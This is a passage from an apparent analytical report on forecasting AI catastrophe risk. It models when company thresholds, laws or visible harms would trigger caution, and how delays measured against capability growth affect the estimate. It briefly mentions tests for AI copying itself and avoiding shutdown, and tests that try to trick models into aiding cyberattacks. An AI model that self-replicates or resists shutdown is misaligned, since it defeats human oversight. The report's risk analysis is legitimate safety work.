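| Gap, in spreads | Sudden response, bell-curve trigger | Straight ramp | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 22.0% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 16.6% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 6.4% |

The estimate changes far more with the gap (down a column) than with the shape of the response (across a row). The bell-curve estimate falls by 18.8 points when the gap widens from zero to one spread.

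The chance of a late response differs between the ramp and the bell curve by at most about 0.057, when danger lies about 0.8 of a spread from the midpoint. Multiplying by 55 gives 3.1 points of the estimate. For the logistic curve, the largest difference from the bell curve is about 0.023, or 1.2 points. Part of that difference comes from giving the two curves the same standard deviation. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Logistic distribution* gives a rescaling, by a factor of 1.7, that keeps the logistic within 0.01 of the bell curve everywhere, or about half a point here, but makes its standard deviation slightly larger.

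These are worst cases because they assume all the uncertainty lies in the response. If the forecaster is also unsure of the danger level, each estimate averages over a stretch of the curve, and much of the remaining difference cancels. For example, if the ramp and a bell-curve distribution for the danger level both have a standard deviation of 1, the ramp differs from a bell-curve response by at most 0.6 points.

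By the same arithmetic, a gradual response adds little when its location is already uncertain. The variances of independent quantities add, so a ramp two units wide, whose midpoint has a standard deviation of one unit, has a combined standard deviation of √(1 + 0.33), or about 1.15. With a gap of half a unit, the ramp raises the estimate from 22 to roughly 23 percent.

Cruder shapes can make a bigger difference. Suppose a regulator has two tiers, with half-strength caution from level 9 and full strength from level 11. This staircase has the same average (10) and standard deviation (1) as the bell curve. If danger begins at exactly 10.9, just before the second tier, the staircase gives an estimate of 32.5 percent and the bell curve gives 15 percent, so shape matters almost as much as changing the gap by one standard deviation. If the danger level is uncertain, also with a standard deviation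 of 1, the two estimates never differ by more than 1.2 points. Lopsided curves fall in between. A curve with the same average and standard deviation, in which caution starts at level 9, rises fastest there and approaches full strength exponentially, can differ from the bell curve by almost 9 points when the danger level is exact.

### Where the shape does matter

Caution may never reach full strength, because some companies may work in secret and some countries may refuse to sign any agreement. If caution levels off at 70 percent, the lowest possible risk is 60 − 0.7 × 55 = 21.5 percent, however early society acts. With a gap of one spread, the estimate is 27.6 percent instead of 13.7. The equivalent sudden response has a 30 percent chance of never coming. Solan and colleagues allow for this by counting "never" as a stopping time. The average trigger level is then infinite, so the modeller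 has to state the chance of "never" separately and match the location and spread of the remaining trigger levels.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds such a limit into an economic model. The baseline extinction risk is 1 percent with no spending on safety, and no amount of spending can bring it below 0.5 percent. Because little is known about how much of the risk spending can remove, Jones, an economist at Stanford, varies that share from zero to 100 percent in simulations.

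Risk may also not fall in proportion to caution. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk and spending a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, so early spending reduces risk the most. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* similarly assumes that each unit of safety knowledge cuts the monthly hazard by the same fraction. If equal increases in caution cut the cumulative hazard in the 5-and-60 example by equal fractions, half-strength caution leaves a risk of 19.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent if risk falls in proportion to caution.

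The error could just as well go the other way. If three of the four leading companies stop and the fourth carries on, three-quarters of the industry is being cautious, but the danger may be nearly what it was. A rough way to model this is to assume that the benefit grows with the square of the strength of caution, which gives a risk of 46 percent at half strength.

When the response is sudden but its trigger is uncertain, caution is always either absent or complete, so it doesn't matter whether half measures work. With a gap of zero, the estimate is still 32.5 percent. A gradual response is no longer equivalent here. Its estimate is about 13 points lower or 14 points higher, depending on whether half measures work, and nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

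A modeller can restore the equivalence by redrawing the curve so that its height is the share of avoidable risk that caution has removed. The proof then applies again, but the curve has shifted. In the case where early efforts achieve the most, half the avoidable risk is gone only 29 percent of the way along a straight ramp. For a ramp with a spread of one unit, that is the same as reaching the midpoint 0.7 units sooner. People who disagree about how well half measures work are therefore partly disagreeing about where the trigger is.

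Caution can also slow AI development, which changes how long people are exposed to each level of capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates *state hazard*, which builds up for every month that a model of a given ability is in use, from *step hazard*, which comes from each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so total step hazard stays the same and state hazard increases, unless the extra time goes into research that makes the models safer.

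Suppose AI gains two units of capability a year, full caution cuts that speed by 80 percent, and weaker caution cuts it proportionally less. If caution ramps up from zero to full strength over two units, AI takes two years to cross them. If full caution instead arrives in a single step at the midpoint, the first unit takes half a year and the second takes two and a half, for a total of three years. With a steady state hazard of 0.01 a month, and if caution affects only speed, the risk over the crossing is 21 percent for the ramp and 30 percent for the step. Making the step's trigger uncertain doesn't remove the difference, since the average crossing still takes three years. Any model in which exposure accumulates therefore has to track time as well as capability, and the shape of the response can matter a good deal in such a model.

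Finally, the curves diverge far from the midpoint. At a gap of four spreads, the chance of a late response is 0.07 percent with the logistic curve, 0.003 percent with the bell curve, and zero with the ramp. The first is about 22 times the second. These differences don't visibly change an estimate with a floor of 5 percent, which comes out at 5.0 percent with all three curves. But a forecaster who thinks early caution would work perfectly has no floor, so the whole estimate depends on the tail.

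In a toxicology example from Crump and colleagues, a standard curve and a second curve agree fairly closely over most of the observable range, but at a dose where the first puts the risk at one in 100,000, the second puts it at one in 100. Choosing between such curves might take a lot of data. In *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments*, Haas (1997) compared four common distributions and found that telling them apart reliably takes more than 200 samples. Nobody has 200 observations of governments responding to dangerous AI, so a published estimate of one in ten thousand reflects the choice of curve as much as any knowledge of AI.

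### A test for any model

Real models usually break several of the proof's conditions at once, so it is safer to test the effect of shape than to assume that it is small. Environmental regulators already ask for half of the test. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, tells analysts to check how their findings change with the shape of the important distributions. It also warns that they usually know least about the tails. Guidance on CLU-IN, a site about cleaning up contaminated land, suggests running a separate simulation with each plausible distribution. The other half is to move the location and see whether that matters more:

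1. Run the model with the chosen response function. Record the estimate, the gap and the spread.
2. Swap in at least two other curves with the same average and standard deviation, and leave everything else alone. Include a coarse staircase if the policy has tiers. Record the largest change in the estimate.
3. Put the original curve back and move it up and down the capability scale, by an amount that the evidence can't rule out. Record the largest change again.
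4. Compare the two changes.

With a bell-curve response, a gap of half a unit, a spread of one unit and a known danger level, the starting estimate is 22 percent. Replacing the bell curve with the ramp raises the estimate by 2.6 points, and replacing it with the logistic curve lowers it by 1.2. Moving the response half a unit later raises the estimate by 10.5 points, and moving it half a unit earlier lowers it by 8.2. A fairly modest shift in location can therefore change the estimate about four times as much as the larger of the two changes in shape.

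Haan, Storm and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of Parameter Distributions on Uncertainty Analysis of Hydrologic Models*, ran a similar test on a model of water and pollution running off a small field in Arkansas. They changed the shapes of the distributions for eight uncertain inputs, kept each input's average and standard deviation the same, and simulated a storm 1,500 times for each set of shapes. The 90 percent range for runoff was between 44 and 55 millimetres wide for every set. When they kept the original shapes and cut the standard deviations to a half and then a quarter, the width fell from 45 millimetres to 24 and then 13.

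They concluded that good estimates of the average and variance matter more than the exact distribution. Their evidence is stronger for the variance, since they never changed the averages. Dissolved nitrogen was much more sensitive to shape than runoff was, and the width of its range more than doubled between one set of shapes and another. A modeller who cares about several outputs should run the test on each.

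If the swap changes the estimate more than the move does, the most likely causes are a cap on caution, half measures that work unusually well or badly, or a response that changes how long AI spends at each level. The modeller should then study that mechanism, because trying more curves won't explain the result. If the move matters more, the modeller should focus on locating the trigger and danger levels. The test is easy to rig, though, because a small enough move in step 3 will make any curve look important, so the size of the move must be based on evidence about how early or late companies and governments might act.

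## Estimating when caution takes effect

Caution takes effect at the trigger level plus whatever capability AI gains during the response delay. Some evidence on both comes from AI companies, which have used their own triggers since 2023, from economics experiments on how groups behave when nobody knows the threshold for disaster, and from several organisations that track the pace of AI progress. Most of this evidence suggests that people pay attention to a danger early but adopt binding precautions late, and that the capability gained during the delay can exceed a forecaster's entire range of uncertainty about the trigger level.

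### Compute, tests and visible harm

Some laws tie caution to training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at $10^{26}$. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run needs before starting it, so a compute trigger can take effect before the model exists.

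Compute is a poor guide to ability, and it gets worse with time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, includes an illustration in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model that once needed $10^{26}$ calculations needs about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ two years later. If the legal threshold stays the same, developers can then build much more capable models without crossing it. A forecaster who relies on a compute trigger should therefore raise the estimated ability level at which it takes effect for every year that legislators leave the threshold unchanged.

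Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but they can trigger caution only when someone runs them, which in practice means when a new model is ready. If each new model is 5 index points better than the last, the first model to reach the trigger will overshoot it by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.5 on average. Tests also stop being informative once the best models pass every item, and the company then has to decide by other means whether those models have crossed the threshold.

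Visible harm can trigger caution without a test or prior agreement, and it may be the only kind of trigger that can move a reluctant government. It also tends to come late, because AI must already be some way towards the danger level before it can do serious damage. Even then, somebody has to misuse a system, or it has to fail in a way that people notice, and AI keeps improving in the meantime.

Suppose AI becomes able to do serious, visible damage 15 points below the danger level, and capability grows by 14 points a year. That leaves a window of a little over a year. If damaging events then happen at random about once a year, the chance of at least one inside the window is $1 - e^{-15/14}$, or 66 percent. But only some events prompt governments to act, and if one in four does, the chance falls to 23 percent. If governments also need six months to act, the event has to come in the first seven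 months of the window, and the chance is 13 percent. If AI also improves twice as fast, the chance is about 1 percent.

Harm triggers tend to move with the danger level, which narrows the spread of the gap between them. But the average gap is so close to zero, or below it, that a narrow spread gives little assurance that caution will take effect in time.

### How company triggers have worked

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections, called ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule this out. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm. Google DeepMind sets an alert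 threshold below each of its critical capability levels, and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

These triggers fired early, as their designers intended. A "cannot rule out" rule is also useful because it fires sooner when the company is less sure. The delay was short because the companies had already built most of the safeguards. Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could sell a model past the threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, so it had a strong commercial reason to have them ready.

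Halting development is a greater burden than those safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier policy as having a binary trigger. At a certain threshold, the company would stop training a model unless it could be certain of safety. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to those recommendations on its own.

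The think tank GovAI was fairly sympathetic to the change. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will follow in practice, though GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For a forecaster, the change mostly corrects an earlier assumption. If the old pledge would have failed under pressure, its threshold was never a trigger level in the sense used here, and an estimate that relied on it was too low from the start.

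In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects companies to treat their thresholds loosely in both directions. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, they will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously risky but technically stays below the threshold, they will act as if it had crossed. On this view, the written threshold is only the centre of a distribution of points at which a company might act, and the company's own sense of danger determines the actual point. This flexibility would help if the company judged danger well.

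The hardest test so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, there are two ways to meet this threshold. Either the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years of earlier progress in one year, so if a normal year multiplied effective training compute by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

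Deciding whether a model has crossed such a line has proved difficult. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had done so well on the relevant tests that the tests no longer settled the question, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report from that month did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. It also thought the argument neglected the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

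In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have placed the company below the factor-of-two threshold, when the private version put it roughly at that threshold.

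METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

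On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was unsure. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research.

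Anthropic had a good reason to act on expectations, because the research behind benchmark scores is already finished by the time those scores show faster progress. In an amended filing of November 2, the company admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Acting on an expected crossing removes that lag, but outsiders can't easily check the expectation. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR says the company's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material.

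In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the policy and METR's findings, a few days before the filing, that Anthropic had already crossed the line. If the crossing came as early as mid-July, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise it. On a trend of 14 index points a year, the index would rise about 4.5 points during that delay alone, or about 9 at double the speed.

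Recognising the threshold also didn't lead to anything like a halt. The policy commits Anthropic to plans such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications". Those plans may reduce the risk a lot, but a forecaster should count them as partial caution, with a start date unknown outside the company.

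### Whether society will act in time

Company triggers matter less if governments step in anyway, and people who have thought hard about this disagree on whether they will.

The optimistic case took shape in 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, the United Kingdom held a summit, Congress held hearings, and prominent scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction. AI had done very little harm by then. Optimists argued that if society reacts this strongly to chatbots, it will react much more strongly as the systems become more powerful. Many earlier stories of AI catastrophe had assumed that humanity would mostly ignore the danger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that artificial general intelligence would have no fire alarm, meaning no event after which everybody knows that everybody else agrees it's time to act.

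The optimists also expected capabilities to grow visibly over years instead of jumping suddenly and out of public view. That would give researchers time to demonstrate failures, and regulators time to tighten the rules in response. One forecast from this group gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. In this report's terms, they expected a response function that begins low on the capability scale and climbs steadily.

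Some optimists worry more about bad rules than about having no rules. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 had strong support from both American parties, yet it criminalised getting around copy protection even when people weren't infringing copyright. Legislators could similarly pass AI laws promptly but miss the hard parts of the problem. The calculation shouldn't count a law as an early trigger if it doesn't address the danger.

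Pessimists reply that the optimists have measured attention, while survival depends on restraint. The executive order of 2023 lasted until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it. Many people who now favour waiting for clearer evidence are in effect counting on a warning shot, and pessimists have asked what such an event would need in order to work. It has to happen, and early enough that governments can still act. Beyond that, it has to meet several more conditions:

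- It makes a strong impression on people who aren't specialists.
- The impact comes within a short period, so that people don't get used to it gradually.
- It surprises them enough to change what they believe.
- They blame AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- They turn against further AI development, instead of calling for more AI as the remedy.
- Somebody has a credible policy ready.

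If an event has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of these six conditions, given that it has met the earlier ones, it has about a 26 percent chance of meeting them all. That is close to the one-in-four figure used above for harm triggers. The 80 percent is invented, and it is much too high for some kinds of event.

A pandemic that somebody created with AI's help might not make governments more cautious about AI, though it would certainly alarm them. People still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and proving that a chatbot had contributed to a pathogen would be even harder. Governments would probably also use AI to look for treatments, so the disaster could become an argument for building AI faster. COVID-19 caused an estimated 15 to 35 million excess deaths, and countries have since done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic.

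A cyberattack on essential services meets some of the conditions better. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, though the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was technically more impressive and cut off about 230,000 people, but power came back within hours and few people outside the security community remember it. AI's role in an attack may be fairly easy to establish. But each attack prepares the public for a slightly worse one, and the obvious response is to buy AI for defence.

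Military uses seem even less likely to produce restraint, because when one side uses AI to win a battle, generals on both sides will want more of it.

The optimists and pessimists contradict each other less than they seem to. The optimists have good evidence that AI draws attention while its capabilities are still low, and the pessimists have good reasons to think that even large harms often fail to produce costly restrictions. A forecaster can accept both by expecting weak measures early and binding ones much later, with some chance that the binding ones never come. The optimists' strongest remaining point is that people may react more sharply to a given harm from AI than past disasters such as oil spills would suggest, because AI is new, poorly understood and visibly getting stronger.

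Surveys of forecasters don't resolve this. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week study with 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed. Eleven were domain experts concerned about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned participants and risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

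The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the disagreement, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points separating the median pair.

That question is about a test result, and the study doesn't report how likely anyone thought catastrophe would be after a harmful warning shot. The 5 percent is also an average over both possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still change people's minds a lot. The sceptics said that real-world demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments, which suggests that some influential people will wait for harm or something close to it before they support caution. The groups also disagreed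 about how adequately society would respond to advanced AI, so part of the difference between their estimates of 0.12 and 20 percent may come from disagreement about the gap between the policy trigger and the danger threshold. With 22 participants, picked for their extreme views, the study can't show how voters or ministers would behave.

### Uncertainty about the danger can itself delay caution

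Uncertainty about the danger level widens the spread. Experiments in economics suggest that it can also raise the trigger level, because people cooperate less when they don't know at what level disaster begins.

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost 1 euro each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each player in the group, but if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every player lost 15 euros. Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Most groups with the known threshold avoided the loss, but when the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and groups almost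 always fell short.

The incentives explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150, the others have given 135 chips and the last player is about to give 15. Holding back one 1-euro chip would save that player 95 cents but cost them 15 euros, so they have no reason to do it. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back a chip raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That costs the player 15 cents on average, or 20 cents including the chip's ordinary payout, so the player does better by keeping the euro. The same decision costs the whole group 2 euros, and the group would do best if everybody gave everything.

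Cooperation held up when the researchers instead made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from 10 to 20 euros. Uncertainty about the size of a disaster reduces cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it.

In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same researchers narrowed the range of possible thresholds and found a sharp dividing line in behaviour. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrower than this line, but were almost certain to cross the threshold when it was wider. Given the payoffs above, the line falls at a range about 16 chips wide, where giving a 1-euro chip adds just enough safety to be worthwhile (15/16 + 0.05 ≈ 1).

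Unlike students playing for a few euros, governments can threaten one another, sign treaties and talk for years. The danger level for AI also isn't a number that a computer draws after everyone has paid. But the incentive to free-ride doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, and AI companies have described it when explaining why they won't slow down alone. A forecaster who doubles the uncertainty about the danger level should therefore consider also raising the expected trigger level, at least where caution requires several companies or countries to act together. Lowering it is reasonable for a single cautious regulator, who may act sooner because the danger could be near.

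### Converting delay into capability

The response delay starts before anybody drafts a law or builds a safeguard, since somebody first has to notice that AI has reached the trigger level. To put the whole delay on the same scale as the two levels, multiply it by the rate of progress:

$$g = r\tau$$

Here *r* is the capability AI gains per year and $\tau$ (tau) is the delay in years. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start. At 14 points a year, AI would gain about 21 points in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed a much shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps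 to build the next one.

| Delay | Capability gained at 14 points a year | At double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 18 months | 21 | 42 |
| 18 months, after a year of debate | 35 | 70 |

If every leading developer observes a wait of the kind Amodei describes, it delays 2 to 3.5 points of progress and gives safety researchers time to catch up. If only one does, the others gain those points while it waits. Even if all of them wait, it would take six to nine such waits to make up for an 18-month start-up period.

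METR's other recent finding is part of the evidence on whether double speed is realistic. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

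Epoch AI, however, tracks the best public score from any developer, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past, using the company's internal version of the index. METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. At 1.4 times the Epoch trend, an 18-month delay amounts to about 29 points, two-fifths of the way from 21 to 42. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at the messier work that a catastrophe might require.

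Doubling the 14 points may also count the same acceleration twice, because the trend already includes many of the months when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The double-speed column is best read as a plausible bad case.

AI progress could keep accelerating after its pace doubles, so a doubling isn't the worst case. Cotra points out that doubling the overall pace requires speeding up researchers by far more than two times. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4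 to 9 times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. If researchers are already that much faster, the next models could speed them up again.

In that case, multiplying by a fixed rate gives too small an answer. If the rate starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year, the capability gained over $\tau$ years is

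$$g = 14 \times \frac{2^{\tau} - 1}{\ln 2}$$

An 18-month delay then worsens the estimate by 37 points instead of 21. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though that is a weaker claim than predicting a doubling every year.

A forecaster also needs a standard deviation for *g*. If the delay and the rate are independent, its variance is

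$$\sigma_g^2 = r^2\sigma_\tau^2 + \tau^2\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_r^2\sigma_\tau^2$$

where *r* and $\tau$ now stand for averages. Take a delay of 18 months, give or take 6, and a rate of 21 points a year, give or take 7, which puts both 14 and 28 within one standard deviation. The capability gained is then 31.5 points with a standard deviation of about 15. The uncertainties in the delay and in the rate contribute equally. Somebody who entered only the 21 points from the table would be starting ten points too low and with far too much confidence.

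Treating *g* as independent of the rate of progress is a simplification. Rapid progress might frighten legislators into acting faster, which would keep *g* low. It might equally give them less time to understand what they are regulating. The first effect seems more likely during an obvious emergency, and the second when the acceleration is happening mostly inside companies.

### A warning eight months ahead

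Recent tests of AI's hacking ability show that an early warning sign can leave little time to respond. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges.

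AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 1, both models had beaten the institute's hardest cybersecurity test. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

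The two announcements came about eight months apart. If a government had used April's result as its trigger and needed 18 months to put binding measures in place, those measures would have started in October 2027, ten months after the December result. A 90-day response would have taken effect by the end of July. Epoch AI's trend rises a little over 9 points in eight months, less than half its rise over 18 months.

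Neither range marks the danger level. The institute ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and no active defenders on the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real attack on a well-defended network would be harder, so the true gap in cybersecurity may be wider than eight months. But the institute designed its ranges to measure this ability and still misjudged how long the hardest one would last. A legislator who counts on several years between the first warning and the danger would need a more accurate forecast than these specialists made.

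Results on Zero Energy jumped from complete failure with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra. If the trigger had been a moderate success rate on that test, say 30 percent, no released model would have scored near that threshold as a warning. A test-based trigger therefore needs a series of progressively easier tests leading up to the one that matters.

### Building the distribution

A single bell curve for the trigger level lumps together routes to caution that have little in common. It is clearer to list the routes, estimate how likely each is to bring binding caution first, and give each its own trigger level and delay. In the following example, levels are points above today's best model on Epoch AI's index, and all the inputs are illustrative.

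| Route to binding caution | Chance | Trigger level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law based on compute or tests | 40% | 10, give or take 8 | 18 months |
| A company threshold that holds under pressure | 20% | 5, give or take 5 | 3 months |
| Visible harm | 30% | 30, give or take 15 | 12 months |
| None | 10% | never | – |

At 14 points a year, the law takes effect at level 31 on average, the company's safeguards at 8.5 and the response to harm at 44. If we assume for now that danger begins at exactly 40, the law is late 13 percent of the time, the company's safeguards almost never, the response to harm 61 percent of the time and the last route always. Weighting these figures by the probability of each route gives a 33 percent chance of a late response. Using the earlier risks of 5 percent for a timely response and 60 percent for a late one, the headline estimate is 23 percent.

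At double speed, the law takes effect at level 52 on average and is late 93 percent of the time, while the response to harm is late 88 percent of the time. The overall chance of a late response rises to 74 percent and the catastrophe estimate to 46 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about when society will start to act. Halving the law's delay to nine months would bring the estimate back to 28 percent, because the law would again take effect at level 31.

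The company route deserves the most suspicion. It has the lowest trigger and the shortest delay, so nearly all the probability a forecaster gives it counts toward avoiding catastrophe. The record supports this route for safeguards that a company can build while still selling its models, but much less for a halt. If only a halt would prevent the catastrophe in question, most of the route's 20 percent belongs in the other rows.

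The forecaster should also update the table as AI improves. Suppose the best models gain 10 points and no route has yet triggered binding caution. That rules out half of the law's possible trigger levels, 84 percent of the company's, and only 9 percent of those for visible harm. After rescaling, the chance that harm will be the trigger rises from 30 to 45 percent, and the chance of no binding caution rises from 10 to 17 percent. Even at the original speed, the headline estimate rises from 23 to 35 percent, although there has been no accident, new law or broken promise.

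## Estimating where danger begins

The last example put the danger level at exactly 40 points above today's best model. Nobody knows the real figure, and it is harder to estimate than the trigger level. Forecasters of triggers can study how companies have already acted on them and what laws governments have passed. But no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that headline estimates describe, and the first one might leave nobody able to learn from it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the term "evidence dilemma" for developers' need to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them.

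Koessler and colleagues point out that the danger level also depends on how many people would misuse a model, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. AI companies know most about the models and governments know most about the attackers, so neither can easily estimate the risk alone. Any figure for the danger level applies only to a particular set of users, safeguards and defences.

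### A dangerous ability on a list

The simplest definition puts the danger level at the point where a model first has a particular ability. Karnofsky chose tripwire capabilities partly by the damage they could do. Each should carry a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion, even after society reacts to early incidents. AI that excels at fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their fraud detection before the losses became enormous. Karnofsky does list AI that lets a moderately well-funded state hack as well as the top intelligence services, though he considers the case for very high damage weaker there than for biological weapons.

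Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For the hacking tripwire, experts like those in a mid-sized state programme would use the AI to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. A model that succeeded in these attacks might still fail in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to check, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it had crossed the tripwire.

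A model can gain a listed ability without causing a catastrophe. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI delayed public access and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

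Such safeguards raise the level at which danger begins, but a refusal rate doesn't show by how much. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky ones, which should make repeated attempts harder.

Companies also set their thresholds for smaller harms than those in headline estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and finds that the company doesn't explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. Extinction is a far larger harm, so a forecaster who copies a company's threshold into an estimate of extinction risk will probably put the danger level too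 low.

### Modelled risk above an accepted limit

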